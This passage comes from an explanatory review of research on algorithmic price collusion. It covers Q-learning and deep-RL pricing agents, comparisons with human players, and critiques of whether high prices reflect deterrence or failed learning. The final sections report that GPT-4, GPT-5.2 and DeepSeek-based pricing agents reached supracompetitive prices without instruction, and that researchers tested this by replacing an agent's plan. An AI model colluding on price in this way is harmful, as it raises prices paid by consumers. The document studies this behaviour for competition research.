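In the tests with random demand, the agents set their prices without knowing the level of demand, but they saw each other's prices afterwards, which economists call perfect monitoring. Calvano and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for many online marketplaces, noting that Amazon lets sellers look up the current and past prices of any product. Where sellers see only their own sales or a general market price, they may not know whether a bad month was caused by a rival's cheating or by weak demand. In the standard model of this problem, by the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984), sellers start a price war whenever the market looks weak, even if no one has cheated. In a 2021 follow-up, the Calvano team put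 Q-learning agents in such a market and found that they could still learn to collude. Their price wars were again temporary, and either cheating or a fall in demand could start one.

### Sellers that take turns

Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had two sellers take turns setting prices, because sellers rarely change prices at the same moment. Each seller set a price, kept it for two periods, and saw its rival's reply in between. The products were identical and cost nothing to make. All buyers went to the cheaper seller, and total demand at price p was 1 − p, which makes the monopoly price 0.5. Each seller's state was its rival's current price.

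When the agents could choose among seven prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in a Nash equilibrium with profits above the competitive benchmark. In 241 of them, the sellers earned the full monopoly profit. Klein then forced one seller to cut its price in each of those 241 runs. The sellers undercut each other for several periods, and then the price jumped straight back to 0.5. The seller that had been forced to cut its price lost more in the price war than it had gained from the cut. The jump came at different times in different runs, so the recovery looked gradual when Klein averaged them.

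With 25 prices, however, hardly any runs ended in equilibrium. Most settled into Edgeworth cycles, in which the two sellers undercut each other in small steps until the price was very low, then one raised it sharply and the cycle began again. The same seller always made the jump, which is costly because the rival keeps all the customers until the rival's next move. The other seller did better by waiting. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, but the seller that made the jumps was not playing its best reply. With more prices to choose from, the agents' high profits looked less like a mutual arrangement and depended more on one seller's failure to find a better strategy.

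### A proof in the prisoner's dilemma

With 15 prices, an agent's strategy is a list of 225 responses, and no two sessions produce exactly the same list. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has only four states and two actions, so researchers can read a strategy directly from the Q-table and sometimes prove what will happen. Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners in self-play can learn the Pavlov strategy, also known as win-stay-lose-shift, in this setting.

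*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) explains the intuition behind results of this kind. In its version of the game, each player earns 25 if both defect and, in the most generous variant, 48 if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator earns 12.

Suppose that both agents currently defect in every state. At δ = 0.95, defecting forever is worth 25/0.05 = 500, and repeated updates move the table entry for defecting towards that value. If the entry for cooperating is still higher, perhaps because it started high and the agent has rarely cooperated, the agent will eventually switch. An agent that switches alone earns 12 and soon switches back. But if both switch at about the same time, each earns 48 and the update reinforces the choice. This is more likely in self-play, because both agents run the same algorithm.

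The agents now cooperate after a round of mutual defection but still defect after a round of mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two. Kasberger and colleagues call this strategy win-shift-lose-shift. The same process can then repeat in the state that follows mutual cooperation. Defecting there is worth about 724 as long as the alternation lasts, and if the entry for cooperating is higher, both agents switch to cooperating there too. They are then playing Pavlov and cooperate in every round, which is worth 48/0.05 = 960.

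Cooperation between these agents begins with optimistic table entries and a coincidence of timing, not with any agent working out that threats deter cheating. Pavlov still punishes defection. If one player defects, the players' last moves differ, so both defect in the next round and then cooperate again. This is a stick-and-carrot strategy with a one-round punishment, a simple relative of the pattern that Calvano and colleagues found in their pricing agents.

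Pavlov's single round of punishment deters defection only when the temptation is small. If R is the reward for mutual cooperation, an agent that defects gains 50 − R at once and loses R − 25 in the next round. With R = 40, the gain is 10 and the loss, discounted by δ = 0.95, is about 14, so Pavlov is an equilibrium. With R = 32, the gain is 18 and the discounted loss is less than 7, so it is not. Kasberger and colleagues found that with R = 32, the same δ and a lot of exploration, 92 percent of their agents learned always to defect. They describe Pavlov as an equilibrium in that case too, but these payoffs imply that it is not, which may be why most of the agents learned to defect.

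### Comparison with human players

People also collude without talking, so it matters in practice whether algorithms do it more. Kasberger and colleagues compared algorithms with people in twelve versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, combining three values of R with four discount factors. The human data came from earlier laboratory experiments and 240 new participants.

When the algorithms used the learning settings from Calvano and colleagues, they cooperated less than people in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The difference was largest where cooperation was possible but risky. With δ = 0.75 and R = 40, people cooperated about 60 percent of the time and the algorithms less than 1 percent. Much more exploration helped the algorithms cooperate only where cooperation was most attractive. With δ = 0.95 and R at 40 or 48, they cooperated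 two to four percentage points more than people did.

People and the algorithms also used different strategies to cooperate. In the games most favourable to cooperation, tit-for-tat and grim trigger together accounted for 83 to 95 percent of human strategies. The algorithms mostly used Pavlov and win-shift-lose-shift, neither of which people played in these experiments, along with some tit-for-tat. Grim trigger punishes a defection forever, so it can deter one even at R = 32, where Pavlov cannot. This fits the finding that people did better than the algorithms in the harder games.

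The near-absence of grim trigger among algorithms depended on how they were trained. In the usual set-up, the same two agents face each other throughout. When Kasberger and colleagues instead shuffled agents within groups of ten, as laboratories do with human participants, grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. Win-shift-lose-shift disappeared, and cooperation fell below 10 percent except at δ = 0.95 with R at 40 or 48. Pairs that restarted regularly with the same partner kept their old strategies, so fresh starts alone do not explain the change. Collusion among Q-learners seems to depend a good deal on two particular agents having adapted to each other. Similarly, when Calvano and colleagues gave trained pricing agents new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 percent. It recovered to nearly its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

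The comparison with people had a different result in a pricing game. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) compared people and Q-learning agents in the same simple market. Sellers offered identical products and could charge any whole number from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated buyers would each pay up to 4, and all of them bought from the cheapest seller. The competitive price was 1. The people played three games, each with a new group of opponents.

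| Sellers in the market | Average price, people (first game) | Average price, people (third game) | Average price, algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 2.14 | 2.84 | 3.97 |
| Three | 1.57 | 2.40 | 2.26 |

With two sellers, the algorithms were clearly more collusive than people. With three, they colluded more than beginners but no more than people playing their third game. However, Werner had chosen the algorithm's learning settings to perform well, as a firm might. The result was similar with other settings.

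The most successful agents had again learned a version of Pavlov. They charged 4 if everyone had just charged 4 or everyone had just charged 1, and they charged 1 in nearly all other cases. The payoffs under a one-round punishment explain much of the difference between two-seller and three-seller markets. Two sellers at the monopoly price earn 120 each. A seller that cuts to 3 earns 180 once and then 30 in the punishment round, so it gains 60 and loses 90. With three sellers, the monopoly price brings only 80 each, so the same cut gains 100 and the punishment costs 60. Agents in three-seller markets therefore need longer punishments or a lower common price. Werner found that many of them learned longer punishments, but often ones that worked only with the opponents they had trained with.

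Some people noticed that the algorithm always returned to 4 after a round in which everyone charged 1. A human seller could then charge 3 in the next round, take the whole market, and go back to 1 in the round after that. Against one algorithm, this earns an average of 105 per round, less than the 120 from steady cooperation. Against two algorithms, it earns 100, more than the 80 from cooperation. By the third game, about 29 percent of people in both kinds of market were exploiting the algorithm this way, and 61 percent cooperated with a single algorithm.

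Markets that mixed people and algorithms were on the whole no more collusive than all-human ones. One person and one algorithm reached an average price of 2.61, statistically indistinguishable from the 2.48 reached by two people. In three-seller markets, the price was lower with one algorithm (1.32) than with three people (1.86), because the two human sellers rarely coordinated with the algorithm at the same time. In this experiment, a firm that adopts such software has little to gain until its rival adopts it too.

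The two studies differ less than they seem to. Werner's two-seller agents explored for an extremely long time, in a game where one round of punishment is enough to deter a price cut. Kasberger and colleagues also found algorithms slightly more cooperative than people under similar conditions. Klein found that Q-learning agents that took turns setting prices did no better than human players in an earlier experiment with the same kind of market. Algorithms collude more than people in two-seller markets when cooperation is well rewarded and training is long, but these results don't support a general claim that they do.

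### Faster learning

The long training time is the weakest point of the case. If prices change once an hour, the roughly one million periods Q-learning needs would take more than a century. Firms could train their software in a simulation first, but the experiment with new partners shows that much of what an agent learns about colluding is specific to one opponent.

Calvano and colleagues expected more advanced algorithms to learn faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested this in the same two-seller market with soft actor-critic, a deep reinforcement learning method. Q-learning treats prices as unrelated labels, whereas soft actor-critic uses neural networks to estimate how profit varies over a continuous range of prices. Each observation therefore also changes its estimates for nearby prices. Soft actor-critic explores less where it has a clearly good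 response and more where it is uncertain. It also maximises average profit per period, without discounting future profits.

These agents could reach collusive outcomes within 50,000 periods, about a twentieth of the time Q-learning needed, though that is still nearly six years at one price per hour. They were also much less reliable. Individual runs had profit gains between 10 and 60 percent, and the average was about 30 percent, lower than the roughly 40 percent that two sellers would show if they picked prices at random. When Frick forced a one-period price cut, it was unprofitable in only 36 percent of the tested cases, compared with more than 95 percent for Q-learning. Even that 36 percent is hard to interpret, because the share had been 41 percent after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive and undercutting could bring little gain.

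When a price cut was unprofitable, both prices followed the familiar pattern of falling sharply and then gradually returning. In one run that Frick mapped in detail, the agents did not punish small cuts but responded to large ones by settling near the competitive price. Most of the profitable cuts raised the deviator's profit by well under 1 percent, so the incentive to deviate was usually tiny.

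Frick also tried another deep-learning method, proximal policy optimisation, which reached profit gains above 80 percent in only about 5,000 periods. But its agents learned no punishments and charged high prices whatever the rival did.

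## Whether the high prices are collusion or a failure to learn

Frick's last group of agents charged high prices without punishing anything, so a high price alone cannot show that sellers are deterring each other. The argument that Q-learning agents collude in Harrington's sense needs four claims:

- After training, prices are well above the competitive level.
- When an experimenter makes one agent cut its price, a spell of low prices follows and the agent loses more than it gained.
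- The agents keep prices high because cutting does not pay, and not because they have failed to learn that it would.
- Firms that used such software in a real market would get the same result.

Critics accept that the simulated prices are high and dispute most of the rest.

### Collusion by mistake

Doubts about the agents' competence go back to one of the earliest experiments. *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2008) studied firms that choose how much to produce, with the price falling as total output rises. It varied the number of firms, the learning rate, the discount factor and the agents' memory. According to *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* (Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria, 2025), average profits were between the competitive and monopoly levels in every setting.

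An agent without memory cannot punish anyone. Waltman and Kaymak saw this as an advantage of Q-learning, because it could explain collusive behaviour among firms that cannot punish or communicate with each other. Under Harrington's definition, the same result looks like a mistake, since each agent could have earned more by producing more.

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar problem among agents that buy and sell a storable good, with battery operators as the example. The agents saw only past market prices and their own payoffs, and soon made decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin argue that the agents' imperfect exploration could explain this better than excessive sophistication. They also found that a regulator could restore good outcomes by intervening while the agents were still learning.

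Whether high prices are collusion or a failure to learn can depend on how the agents explore. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call high prices "genuine" collusion if a reward-punishment scheme supports them and "spurious" if the agents are merely missing a chance to earn more. They compared the random exploration of their 2020 experiment with optimistic initialisation, in which every entry in the Q-table starts higher than any price could earn. The test market had two sellers offering identical products that cost 1 to make, and buyers who would pay up to 2. Under optimistic initialisation, each price the agent tries earns less than its entry, so the entry drops and a different price moves to the top. The agent tries different prices this way without any random choices, but it stops exploring once the entries match the payoffs it has seen. It may never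 retry a low price that did badly early on, when its rival was also charging little.

Without memory, the randomly exploring agents almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while the optimistic agents settled at much higher prices. The same happened when the agents had memory but gave almost no weight to future profits (a discount factor near zero). As in the 2020 experiment, agents that explored at random colluded only when they were patient and had memory, so poor exploration explains some high prices but not all. Calvano and colleagues suspect that Waltman and Kaymak's agents reduced their exploration too quickly to learn properly.

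### What a punishment proves

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) give the most detailed critique of the 2020 experiment in *Artificial Collusion*. They argue that a rival's response to a forced price cut, followed by a recovery in prices, does not establish a collusive equilibrium. Their counterexample uses only two prices, 1.92 and 1.47. Both sellers charge 1.92 unless seller A alone cut its price in the last period, in which case both charge 1.47.

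If an experimenter makes A cut its price once, both sellers charge 1.47 in the next period and then return to 1.92. A gains 0.030 in the period of the cut and loses 0.115 in the next, so the cut is unprofitable at any δ above 0.27. Although this looks exactly like a reward-punishment scheme, the high price lasts only because B has not learned that it could cut its price in every period without any response from A, and earn 0.368 each time instead of 0.337.

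Den Boer and colleagues also object that the 2020 results were mostly averages, which could hide many sessions with no punishment. But more than 95 percent of the tested price cuts lost money, so fewer sessions could have lacked punishment than they suggest. Still, *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) showed that a price cut can lose money even when the rival doesn't respond.

Courthoud kept each agent from seeing its rival's price. Each agent chose from five prices, and its state was its own last price. Over 100 simulations, prices still ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one. When Courthoud made one agent cut its price, the rival continued as before. The agent that had cut its price then punished itself by charging an even lower price and earning less than usual for a few periods, before going back to its old price.

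This habit survives because the agent rarely explores twice in a row. Suppose that late in training it tries a price cut at random. The cut raises its profit at once, but the Q-learning update also adds the value of the next state, "I have just cut my price". In that state the agent habitually charges the even lower price, so the state has a low value and the cut seems like a bad choice. To find out that repeating the cut would be profitable, the agent would have to explore again in the next period. With an exploration rate of 1 percent, it explores in two consecutive periods about once in 10,000 periods.

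A rival cannot react to a price cut it cannot see, so each agent would do best to maximise its current profit in every period. The high prices are therefore a mistake, and when Courthoud retrained one agent against an unchanged rival, the agent found a more profitable strategy. But Courthoud points out that the behaviour fits the wording of Harrington's definition of collusion, because each agent's strategy rewards high prices and punishes departures from them. The definition seems to need a further condition, that the seller cannot escape the punishment by changing its own behaviour.

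*On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) gives a different reason to doubt that the high prices are collusion. In its simulations, price increases set off aggressive price wars, just as price cuts did. A human cartel would have little reason to punish a member for charging too much. Some pairs of algorithms even settled on outcomes worse than the competitive equilibrium and punished departures from them.

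Calvano and colleagues replied in 2023 to an earlier version of the paper. They argued that grim trigger also punishes price increases and that the collusion is still genuine, though they admitted that the behaviour is puzzling. Both sides can be right, because starting a price war after every unfamiliar price still makes price cuts unprofitable. But Epivent and Lambin's finding undermines the idea that the agents have developed punishments in order to keep prices high.

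### Inside a two-price learner

Den Boer and colleagues also examined how Q-learning works in a market with only the competitive and monopoly prices, where each agent has 16 possible strategies and there are 256 strategy pairs. They checked every pair for equilibrium at each discount factor δ and exploration rate ε, and found only three kinds of equilibrium: both agents always compete, both play grim trigger, or both play Pavlov.

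Constant competition is always an equilibrium, but grim trigger and Pavlov are equilibria only when exploration is low enough. A threat has little effect on a rival that chooses most of its prices at random. At δ = 0.95, grim trigger becomes an equilibrium once the exploration rate ε falls below 0.52, and Pavlov once it falls below 0.29. In the researchers' main simulations, exploration fell to these levels after 6,633 and 12,308 periods, and the two strategies began to spread at about those times. At the slower rate of decline in the 2020 experiment, ε reaches 0.29 only after about 308,000 periods.

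The table shows where 1,000 simulations ended.

| Final pair of strategies | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both play Pavlov | 41% |
| Both play grim trigger | 2.4% |
| Both always compete | 3.6% |
| No equilibrium | about 53% |

About 57 percent of the simulations therefore ended without a collusive equilibrium, yet both agents charged the monopoly price about 75 percent of the time. Even if the Pavlov and grim trigger pairs had charged that price in every period, they would account for only 43 of those 75 percentage points. The rest came from pairs in which at least one agent could have earned more by changing its strategy.

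Den Boer and colleagues conclude that Q-learning does not "systematically" learn to collude, where "systematically" means with probability one. This is a demanding standard. A program that colludes four times in ten would not meet it, but would still concern a competition authority.

Error also cannot explain the high prices in the half of the 2020 sessions that ended in equilibrium. When both sellers charge the same high price, a cut always raises current profit, so keeping the price is a best reply only if the rival's later reaction would make the cut unprofitable. The high prices in both studies therefore seem to result from a mix of deterrence and error.

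The researchers also call this collusion "pre-programmed", because the collusive equilibria exist once a designer lets prices depend on past prices and lets exploration fade. In their view, "autonomous" describes how people see an algorithm, not the algorithm itself. But a designer could make both choices for ordinary reasons without knowing that such equilibria existed.

### Time, price menus and matching software

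Even genuine collusion is of little use to a firm if it arrives too late. Den Boer and colleagues calculated how much each stage of the 2020 experiment adds to a firm's total discounted profit. At the experiment's discount factor of δ = 0.95, everything after the first 165 periods adds less than 0.1 percent of the total. The agents needed at least 400,000 periods to finish learning, so the profits from collusion are worth practically nothing.

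In the first 165 periods, the agents pick nearly all their prices at random. Random pricing is profitable in this market because most of the 15 prices lie between the competitive and monopoly levels. Two sellers that choose at random charge 1.70 on average and earn 0.280 each, compared with 0.223 under competition. When the researchers centred the available prices on the competitive price, random sellers earned 0.172. Any profit that matters at this discount factor therefore comes from the choice of available prices.

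A more patient firm would value later profits more. With δ = 0.999975, the relevant period extends to just over 400,000. But in the two-price market, the share of simulations that ended in a collusive equilibrium fell towards zero as δ approached one, even with slower exploration.

The two agents in the experiment also start at the same moment with the same learning settings, price menu and initial table. A firm could compute that table only if it already knew how profits depend on both prices. A real competitor might use a different algorithm, so den Boer and colleagues matched Q-learning against Exp3, a standard method that picks prices at random but gives more weight to those that have earned more. They measured the gain in total discounted profit on a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is monopoly. The results for δ = 0.9999 were as follows.

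| Own software | Gain if the rival uses Q-learning | Gain if the rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Exp3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

These numbers make the choice of algorithm another prisoner's dilemma. Each firm earns more with Exp3 whatever its rival uses, but both would earn more if both used Q-learning than if both used Exp3. At δ = 0.95, the choice made almost no difference.

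This test doesn't show how a fully trained Q-learning agent would fare against Exp3. It covers about 84,500 periods, and at the exploration rate used, the Q-learning agent was still choosing at least 71 percent of its prices at random when the test ended. Exp3 was exploiting an agent that was still in training, so the test shows only the profit lost while learning to collude.

The researchers who ran the 2020 experiment had conceded part of this, acknowledging in their paper that learning was slow, that training outside the market might help little inside it, and that any conclusions were tentative. They still argued that offline training might help. In their 2023 note, Calvano and colleagues pointed to Frick's faster methods but did not discuss den Boer and colleagues' critique. Den Boer and colleagues emphasise a further obstacle to offline training, which is that a firm has to learn how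 its customers respond to prices and can do that only by selling to them.

The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* goes further and suggests that sellers would need an explicit cartel agreement to synchronise so closely. This may overstate the point, since two sellers could get the same program and settings by buying from the same vendor. But the critique shows that the 2020 results do not directly apply to firms that choose their software independently.

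### High prices between sellers that learn well

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that high prices can arise even when both sellers optimise well and neither program contains an explicit threat. The debate so far has assumed that high prices come from either threats or poor learning. The result depends on the concept of regret.

Regret is the difference between what a seller earned and what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout, with the rival's prices held fixed. Suppose products are identical and cost nothing to make, one buyer takes the cheaper product in each round, and a seller can charge 0.5 or 0.8.

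| Round | Rival's price | Seller's price | Profit earned | Profit from always charging 0.5 | Profit from always charging 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Total | | | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The best single price was 0.5, so the seller's regret is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0, or 0.25 per round. A no-regret algorithm, such as Exp3, guarantees that average regret per round shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the rival does.

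A stricter measure, swap regret, is how much more the seller would have earned by consistently replacing each price it used with another. Here, charging 0.5 in place of every 0.8 and 0.8 in place of every 0.5 would have brought in 2.6, so the swap regret is 1.6. Neither measure accounts for how the rival would have reacted to different prices, so an algorithm built to minimise regret is not weighing future punishments. Some researchers have proposed low swap regret as a mark of competitive pricing, and prices do become competitive when neither seller has any swap regret.

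Now suppose the buyer will pay up to 1, so the monopoly price is 1, while the competitive price is close to zero. Seller A uses a no-regret algorithm. Seller B ignores A and draws each price at random between 0 and 1. If A charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 0.5, so A's algorithm has to charge about 0.5 in nearly every round and earns 0.25 on average. B makes the sale when its price is below 0.5 and earns 0.125 on average. The buyer pays 0.375 on average, far above the competitive price, although B uses no sophisticated strategy.

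B can do better with a different distribution. Suppose it charges more than p with probability 0.37/p, for any p between 0.37 and 1. A then earns about 0.37 at every price in that range, so B needs only a slight adjustment to make a price near 1 the best choice for A. B then undercuts A in 63 percent of rounds, and A makes the sale in the rest. Each seller earns about 0.37, so the buyer pays about 0.74. This matches the numerical results of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, who computed B's best distribution for markets with up to 200 possible prices. They proved a much weaker general result, which guarantees B only about 1 percent of the monopoly price. But it applies to any no-regret algorithm that A might use and any strategy with which B does at least as well as by pricing at random.

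If B profits, A must profit too. If B earns an average of c per round, B must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds. A could have charged c/2 in every round and earned an average of at least c²/8, even if the two split the sale whenever their prices tied. Because A uses a no-regret algorithm, it must earn nearly that much.

If A's algorithm has no swap regret, the arrangement can also be an equilibrium, in which neither firm gains by changing its software. B would not earn noticeably more with any other program, however complex, than with the best fixed distribution, and A's algorithm already does as well against a fixed distribution as any other could.

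It is still debatable whether the arrangement is free of threats. A charges close to 1, so B could slightly undercut A in every round and take the whole market for a while. B would earn less in the long run, because A's algorithm would learn to cut its price too. B's restraint therefore depends on A's reaction, as it would under a reward-punishment scheme. But A reacts only because it is learning to earn more given the prices it sees, as a competitive seller also does.

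A definition based on strategy has a problem whether or not A's reaction counts as a punishment. If it does, almost any program that adapts to its rivals contains a punishment, and the definition no longer separates collusion from competition. If it does not, the definition excludes high prices that neither firm has a reason to abandon. The Calvano team preferred Harrington's definition partly because it picked out the high prices that would last, and it loses that advantage here.

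The result has limits as an account of real markets. The model has two sellers and a fixed total demand, and each seller can observe the whole distribution from which its rival draws prices. High prices also require the two sellers to behave differently from each other. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices fall to the competitive level when both sellers use common no-regret methods such as multiplicative weights, which keep shifting towards the prices that have earned most on average.

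### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A researcher with access to the software can tell deterrence from poor learning by changing one condition at a time.

| Test | If the rival's reactions keep prices high | If the agents have failed to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain with a discount factor near zero | Prices fall | Prices can stay high |
| Retrain without memory of past prices | Prices fall | Prices can stay high |
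| Add random exploration during training | Collusive strategies become more common | Prices fall |
| Make each seller cut its price in turn | Both lose, because the rival responds | At least one gains, or a seller punishes itself |
| Compute each agent's best reply to the other's final strategy | Little or no gain | A clear gain |

Exploration is an especially useful test because the two explanations predict opposite effects from more of it. In den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, 1 percent of simulations ended in Pavlov or grim trigger when exploration faded fastest, and 55 percent did when it faded slowest. Adding random exploration moved prices towards cost among the optimistic agents in the 2023 note by Calvano and colleagues.

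The best-reply calculation is the least likely of these tests to produce false positives. It would identify both the two-price counterexample and Courthoud's self-punishing agents as false positives, which a single forced price cut could not. However, the pair of sellers in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* would pass it, so the test can show that high prices are stable but not that the sellers designed or learned a punishment. All five tests require running or inspecting the programs, which a researcher with only market prices cannot do.

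Showing whether firms would get the same result in practice requires separate evidence. Den Boer and colleagues set five conditions for a convincing demonstration: demand varies at random, the firms do not know the demand function in advance, profits include those from the learning period, the programs do not need to start at the same time, and they perform well against reasonable competing algorithms. They believe programs can meet these conditions and cite two that learn to collude. They argue that such a program probably needs one component for colluding, another for competing, and a third that works out which to use against a given rival. A program with a component built for colluding would not be a case of autonomous algorithmic collusion.

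## Pricing agents built on language models

Language model agents can set sensible prices without the long training that Q-learning needs. Fish and colleagues tested whether they would reach collusive prices just as quickly, using 300-period runs of Calvano and colleagues' two-seller market in which the agents could communicate only through their prices. The researchers prompted the agents to seek long-run profit, but did not mention retaliation or price wars, or tell them that the rival was also a program.

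The main runs used GPT-4 in December 2023 and January 2024. The researchers had first tried five models on an easier task, pricing one product without competition. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its test runs, while the other models never did. OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-4, but later studies still use the design of the main runs.

### Two endings to one prompt

Fish and colleagues wrote two versions of the prompt that differed only in their last lines. In both, they told the agent to explore many pricing strategies. In the "profit prompt", they repeated the profit goal and added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the "undercutting prompt", they suggested risky or aggressive experiments and reminded the agent that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

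Each prompt had 21 runs, and both led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. With the undercutting prompt, the price averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods and each seller earned about 0.286, a profit gain of 55 percent. The profit prompt led to clearly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92, and to profits close to the monopoly level.

The undercutting prompt's reminder that pricing below a competitor typically sells more changed how agents priced, even though agents without the reminder already knew this. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the profit prompt whether undercutting a competitor would typically sell more, the agents answered yes in all 20 trials.

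Prompt wording had a similar effect in auctions. Two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally, with the winner paying its own bid. Each bidder's average profit was 11.5 percent of the item's value when the prompt stressed the benefit of low payments, but 0.6 percent when it stressed the benefit of winning. In the second case, nearly all the value went to the seller.

Fish and colleagues also tried to make the agents less patient by rewriting the undercutting prompt to state that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, which the researchers treat as a sign that the high prices are robust. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because any discount factor below 1 fits the new wording, and grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price at discount factors of about 0.39 and above.

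A merchant who chose one of these prompts would have little reason to expect collusion. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, it said it would not.

### Planting a plan

The agents' written plans suggested why the prompts led to different results. Fish and colleagues split the plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and 60 percent of those 221 came from agents given the profit prompt.

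Such a correlation does not show that the text influences the price. To test whether it does, the researchers used a method they call implantation. They reset a finished run to just before one of its early periods and replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, taken from another run. They also erased the agent's notes on what it had learned, in case these contradicted the new plan. Then they let the agent set its price again and compared the new price with the original.

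Over 3,024 such trials, prices rose by 0.039 on average. The increase was 0.058 with the undercutting prompt and 0.020 with the profit prompt, which would make sense if the profit prompt already steered agents away from price wars. The content of the planted sentence must matter, not just the erasure of the notes, because prices fell by 0.038 when the researchers planted sentences about undercutting and erased the notes in the same way. The effect is modest, since prices with the undercutting prompt ended up 0.22 above the competitive level and one planted sentence accounts for only a fraction of that.

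### How strongly the agents punished

Fish and colleagues then checked whether the agents really rewarded high prices and punished low ones. They estimated how an agent's price depended on both sellers' prices in the period before. With the profit prompt, the relationship was

own price now = constant + 0.484 × own last price + 0.103 × rival's last price.

If the rival cuts its price by 0.10, the agent's next price is about 0.01 lower on average. The coefficient of 0.484 means that roughly half of this reduction carries over to the following period, a quarter to the one after, and so on. With the undercutting prompt, the carryover coefficient was only 0.280 and the coefficient on the rival's price was only 0.022. Agents given the profit prompt therefore set higher prices and also reacted more strongly and for longer to a rival's price changes. The researchers describe this pattern as consistent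 with a reward-punishment scheme.

However, the reactions seem too mild to deter price cuts. If both sellers charge 1.80 and one cuts to 1.70 for a single period, the logit formula implies that it gains 0.028 in profit. The average reaction under the profit prompt would then reduce its profit by about 0.011 over all later periods, so the cut would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning agents reacted far more strongly, dropping their price by about 0.24 after a cut of only 0.04. A regression averages over the price changes that occurred, so it could miss a harsh response to a deep cut. Still, this evidence suggests that GPT-4 agents kept prices high partly because their plans warned of price wars, and not because their rivals' actual reactions made price cuts unprofitable.

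Experiments with a different kind of market make incompetence a less likely explanation for high prices. In Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, GPT-4 agents chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. They made close to optimal decisions against rivals that followed fixed or best-reply strategies, but when they played each other they produced too little, and the price sometimes reached twice the competitive level. Their investment decisions, which affected only their own costs, stayed much closer to the optimum.

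### A newer model

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's leading model, using the profit prompt and high reasoning effort. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 (median 1.72). The average profit was 0.272 (median 0.292), a profit gain of 43 percent, or 60 percent at the median. Two sellers that both charged 1.79 in every period would have earned 0.325, so prices must have varied a good deal between runs, sellers or periods.

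GPT-5.2 is far more capable than GPT-4, but it still set prices well above the competitive level. Like GPT-4, it is no longer OpenAI's leading model. The researchers mention a follow-up study that found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic and Google.

### Sellers with different goals, data or software

Collusion is probably easiest between two sellers with the same model and the same prompt. Fish and colleagues made the sellers slightly less alike by giving one the profit prompt and the other the undercutting prompt. Both still charged supracompetitive prices, and the seller with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more.

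Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested larger differences in the same logit market. Their agents used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from 2025 that newer models have overtaken. Each prompt stated a discount factor, 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a myopic one. A run ended when the sellers' prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. The table shows averages over ten runs. Its last column gives the profit gain of two sellers that both charge the average price.

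| Sellers | Average price | Above competitive price | Profit gain at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% | 91% |
| Both patient, one with a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% | 87% |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% | 49% |
| One cannot see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 36% |
| Both myopic | 1.47 | 0% | 0% |

Differences in patience and data clearly lowered prices, but "fragile" seems too strong a word for the collusion that remained. Profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and flattens near the monopoly price, so a price only 10 percent above the competitive level brings half the possible profit gain.

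Keppo and colleagues had predicted the effect of unequal data from a version of grim trigger in which a seller notices a price cut only with probability ρ. In the notation used earlier, its rival needs a discount factor of at least

δ ≥ (π_D − π_M) / [π_D − π_M + ρ(π_M − π_C)].

With the profits from the pricing example, the threshold for δ is 0.39 if sellers notice every price cut, 0.56 if they notice half and 0.87 if they notice one in ten. At δ = 0.95, noticing about one cut in thirty is enough to sustain collusion. The agent without price data could have noticed far more than that by watching its own sales. If its rival cuts from 1.92 to 1.66, the agent's sales fall by 40 percent with no change in its own price. The theory therefore does not really explain why hiding prices had such a large effect. It seems more likely that the agent failed to infer the cuts from its sales. In its written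 reasoning, the agent mentioned the missing data and a decision to leave its price alone, and its rival took advantage by charging slightly less.

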